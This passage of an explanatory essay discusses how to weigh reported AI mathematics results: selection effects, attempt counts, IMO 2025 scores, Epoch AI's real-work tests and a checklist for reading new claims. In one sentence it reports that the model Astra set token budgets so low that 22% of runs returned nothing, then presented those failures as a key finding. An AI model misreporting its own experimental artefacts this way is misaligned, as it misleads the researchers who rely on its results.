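| At least one success among 4,000 problems | 98% | nearly 100% | 50.5% |
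| At least 300 successes among 4,000 problems | almost zero | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Success on one problem named in advance | 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| Failure on one problem named in advance | 99.9% | 90% | 47% |

A success that the company picks out afterward barely helps to tell the two systems apart, even though the theorem is just as true. The full count does tell them apart, and so does a single success on a problem that somebody named beforehand. This is why the Riemann hypothesis is such unusual evidence, leaving aside how much of the work was Alpöge's. A failure on a named problem is only weak evidence against the strong system, because that system fails 90% of the time.

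A longer list of successes helps only if the company also says how many problems it tried. The weak system would solve about four problems out of 4,000, and would solve ten or more less than 1% of the time. But if it tried 10,000, it would solve about ten. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 were so important that a weak system is unlikely to have produced them, but they don't show how often the system succeeds.

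Critics can be selective too. A model that answers 99.9% of easy questions correctly has about a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong in 4,000, and a screenshot of that mistake looks like a screenshot from a model that is constantly wrong. Malek and colleagues also looked for failures, but they published how they chose the puzzles and each model's score on all of them, so readers can at least compare the models with one another.

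### Why capability is not one number

In July 2025, when AI companies were announcing their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Tao argued that whether a task is within the ability of current tools depends on the conditions and the help they are given. He imagined an Olympiad team that might miss bronze under exam rules but win gold with enough help. He also said that he wouldn't comment on competition results that companies reported themselves unless they had disclosed their methods in advance.

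OpenAI and Google both scored exactly 35 points, the threshold for gold and the equivalent of five perfect answers out of six. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The statement covers several of Tao's points, but not how many attempts the model made at each problem or who selected the answers. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organization could not validate the methods, including the computing power and any human involvement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

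The problems also limited what the score could show. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had five easy-to-medium problems and a single "brutal" one, according to ratings by the US team's coach. Any system that could reliably solve medium problems but not brutal ones would therefore have scored 35, so that score covers a wide range of ability. Epoch AI argued that the result was mainly an advance in reliability. A system with an 80% chance of solving each of the five easier problems would solve them all in one attempt only 33% of the time, compared with 77% for a system with a 95% chance on each.

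The extra help is arguably part of what makes AI powerful, since a company can run a thousand copies of a model overnight and no school can do that with a student. This matters to someone deciding whether to buy the system, who would also need to know what the thousand copies cost. But it doesn't justify comparing the system's results with those of a student who had one attempt and a pencil.

Tao's argument also does not mean that enough resources can produce any result. A success rate is well defined under fixed conditions, and some failures persist when the conditions improve. Astra, for example, failed on 56 Erdős conjectures despite repeated attempts and often larger budgets.

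### From mathematics to other work

Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Lee breaks it down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The two models ranked differently in mathematics and programming even though computers can check much of the work in both subjects.

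Epoch AI tested models on its own work to see how they handle less tidy tasks. In a first round, published in October 2026, six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

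*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first on tasks judged by the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. So Astra's record in mathematics gave it no advantage here. Their work met 65% of the criteria, and Epoch AI would have sent every task back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that took judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read.

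In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Lawsen had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

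The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This may be the most useful clue to why success in mathematics doesn't carry over to other tasks. A model with access to Lean can write many proofs and use Lean to discard the ones that fail, without judging their quality itself. Writing many reports helps little if the model can't tell which of two is better.

The study covers only a few tasks at one small organization, which limits the conclusions it can support. Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so a finding that models pass none of the tasks is partly a result of that removal. One unassisted attempt is also very different from the conditions under which Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A closer comparison would have an Epoch AI researcher spend six weeks steering Claude through a single project.

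Other tests of professional work give very different scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers 11 fields including law, biology and chip design, reports a score of 12% for the best model, in the same month that Fable 5.2 scored 82% on a different test. Professional work therefore has no single level of ability that success in mathematics could predict. Success in mathematics is decent evidence about other tasks that are well defined and easy to check, but weak evidence about tasks where somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like.

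A more systematic way to predict results is to measure what each question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, which cover reasoning and different kinds of knowledge, among other things, and tested 15 language models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. These predictions were better than ones made from the question's text without the scales, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

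Profiles like these could explain a mixed record, since a research problem and a list of 1,023 moves score high on different scales. But the ratings cover only the question, not the number of attempts, the harness or the person guiding the model, so a profile measured under one set of conditions may be wrong under another. The study also dates from early 2025 and used questions with known answers, so its method is untested on anything like six weeks of research.

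### What to ask about a new result

Most of the confusion over these results would have cleared up sooner if readers had asked a few questions:

- What exactly was the system? In October's First Proof test, three systems built mainly on GPT-6 Astra models solved nine, seven and four problems.
- Could anyone have passed? Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.
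- How many attempts did the system get, and who or what picked the answer? Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show how differently two models can respond to three more attempts.
- Who chose the problems, and did they know how the models would do? In Berkeley, they were hoping for failures.
- How many problems did the system try? OpenAI answered this in October 2026 but not in August.
- Had somebody already solved it? Kevin Weil's ten Erdős problems all had published solutions.
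- Who did the grading, and how often are they wrong? Aletheia's own checks passed 137 wrong answers.
- What did people contribute? For the Riemann hypothesis, the main record is a four-page letter.
- If the system failed, does it succeed when someone removes the supposed cause? Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks when it had to list only a few moves at a time.

The answers determine which of three claims a result can support. A single success with a sound check shows that a system can do something once. The Riemann proof shows this for Claude and Alpöge together.

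A claim of reliability needs repeated trials, often more than people expect. Astra settled Erdős problem 74 in all six of its attempts, but a system with a 60% success rate would do the same about one time in twenty. A full count over many problems, like OpenAI's in October, instead supports a claim about how often the system succeeds on similar problems.

Showing that a system works unaided requires controlled conditions. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues started each system on a fresh rented computer, allowed only the organizers to connect to it, and arranged in advance to publish the code and logs. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". The systems could still fetch research papers from the internet, so the test shows that they worked without human help, which is a weaker sense of "unaided" than Apple's.
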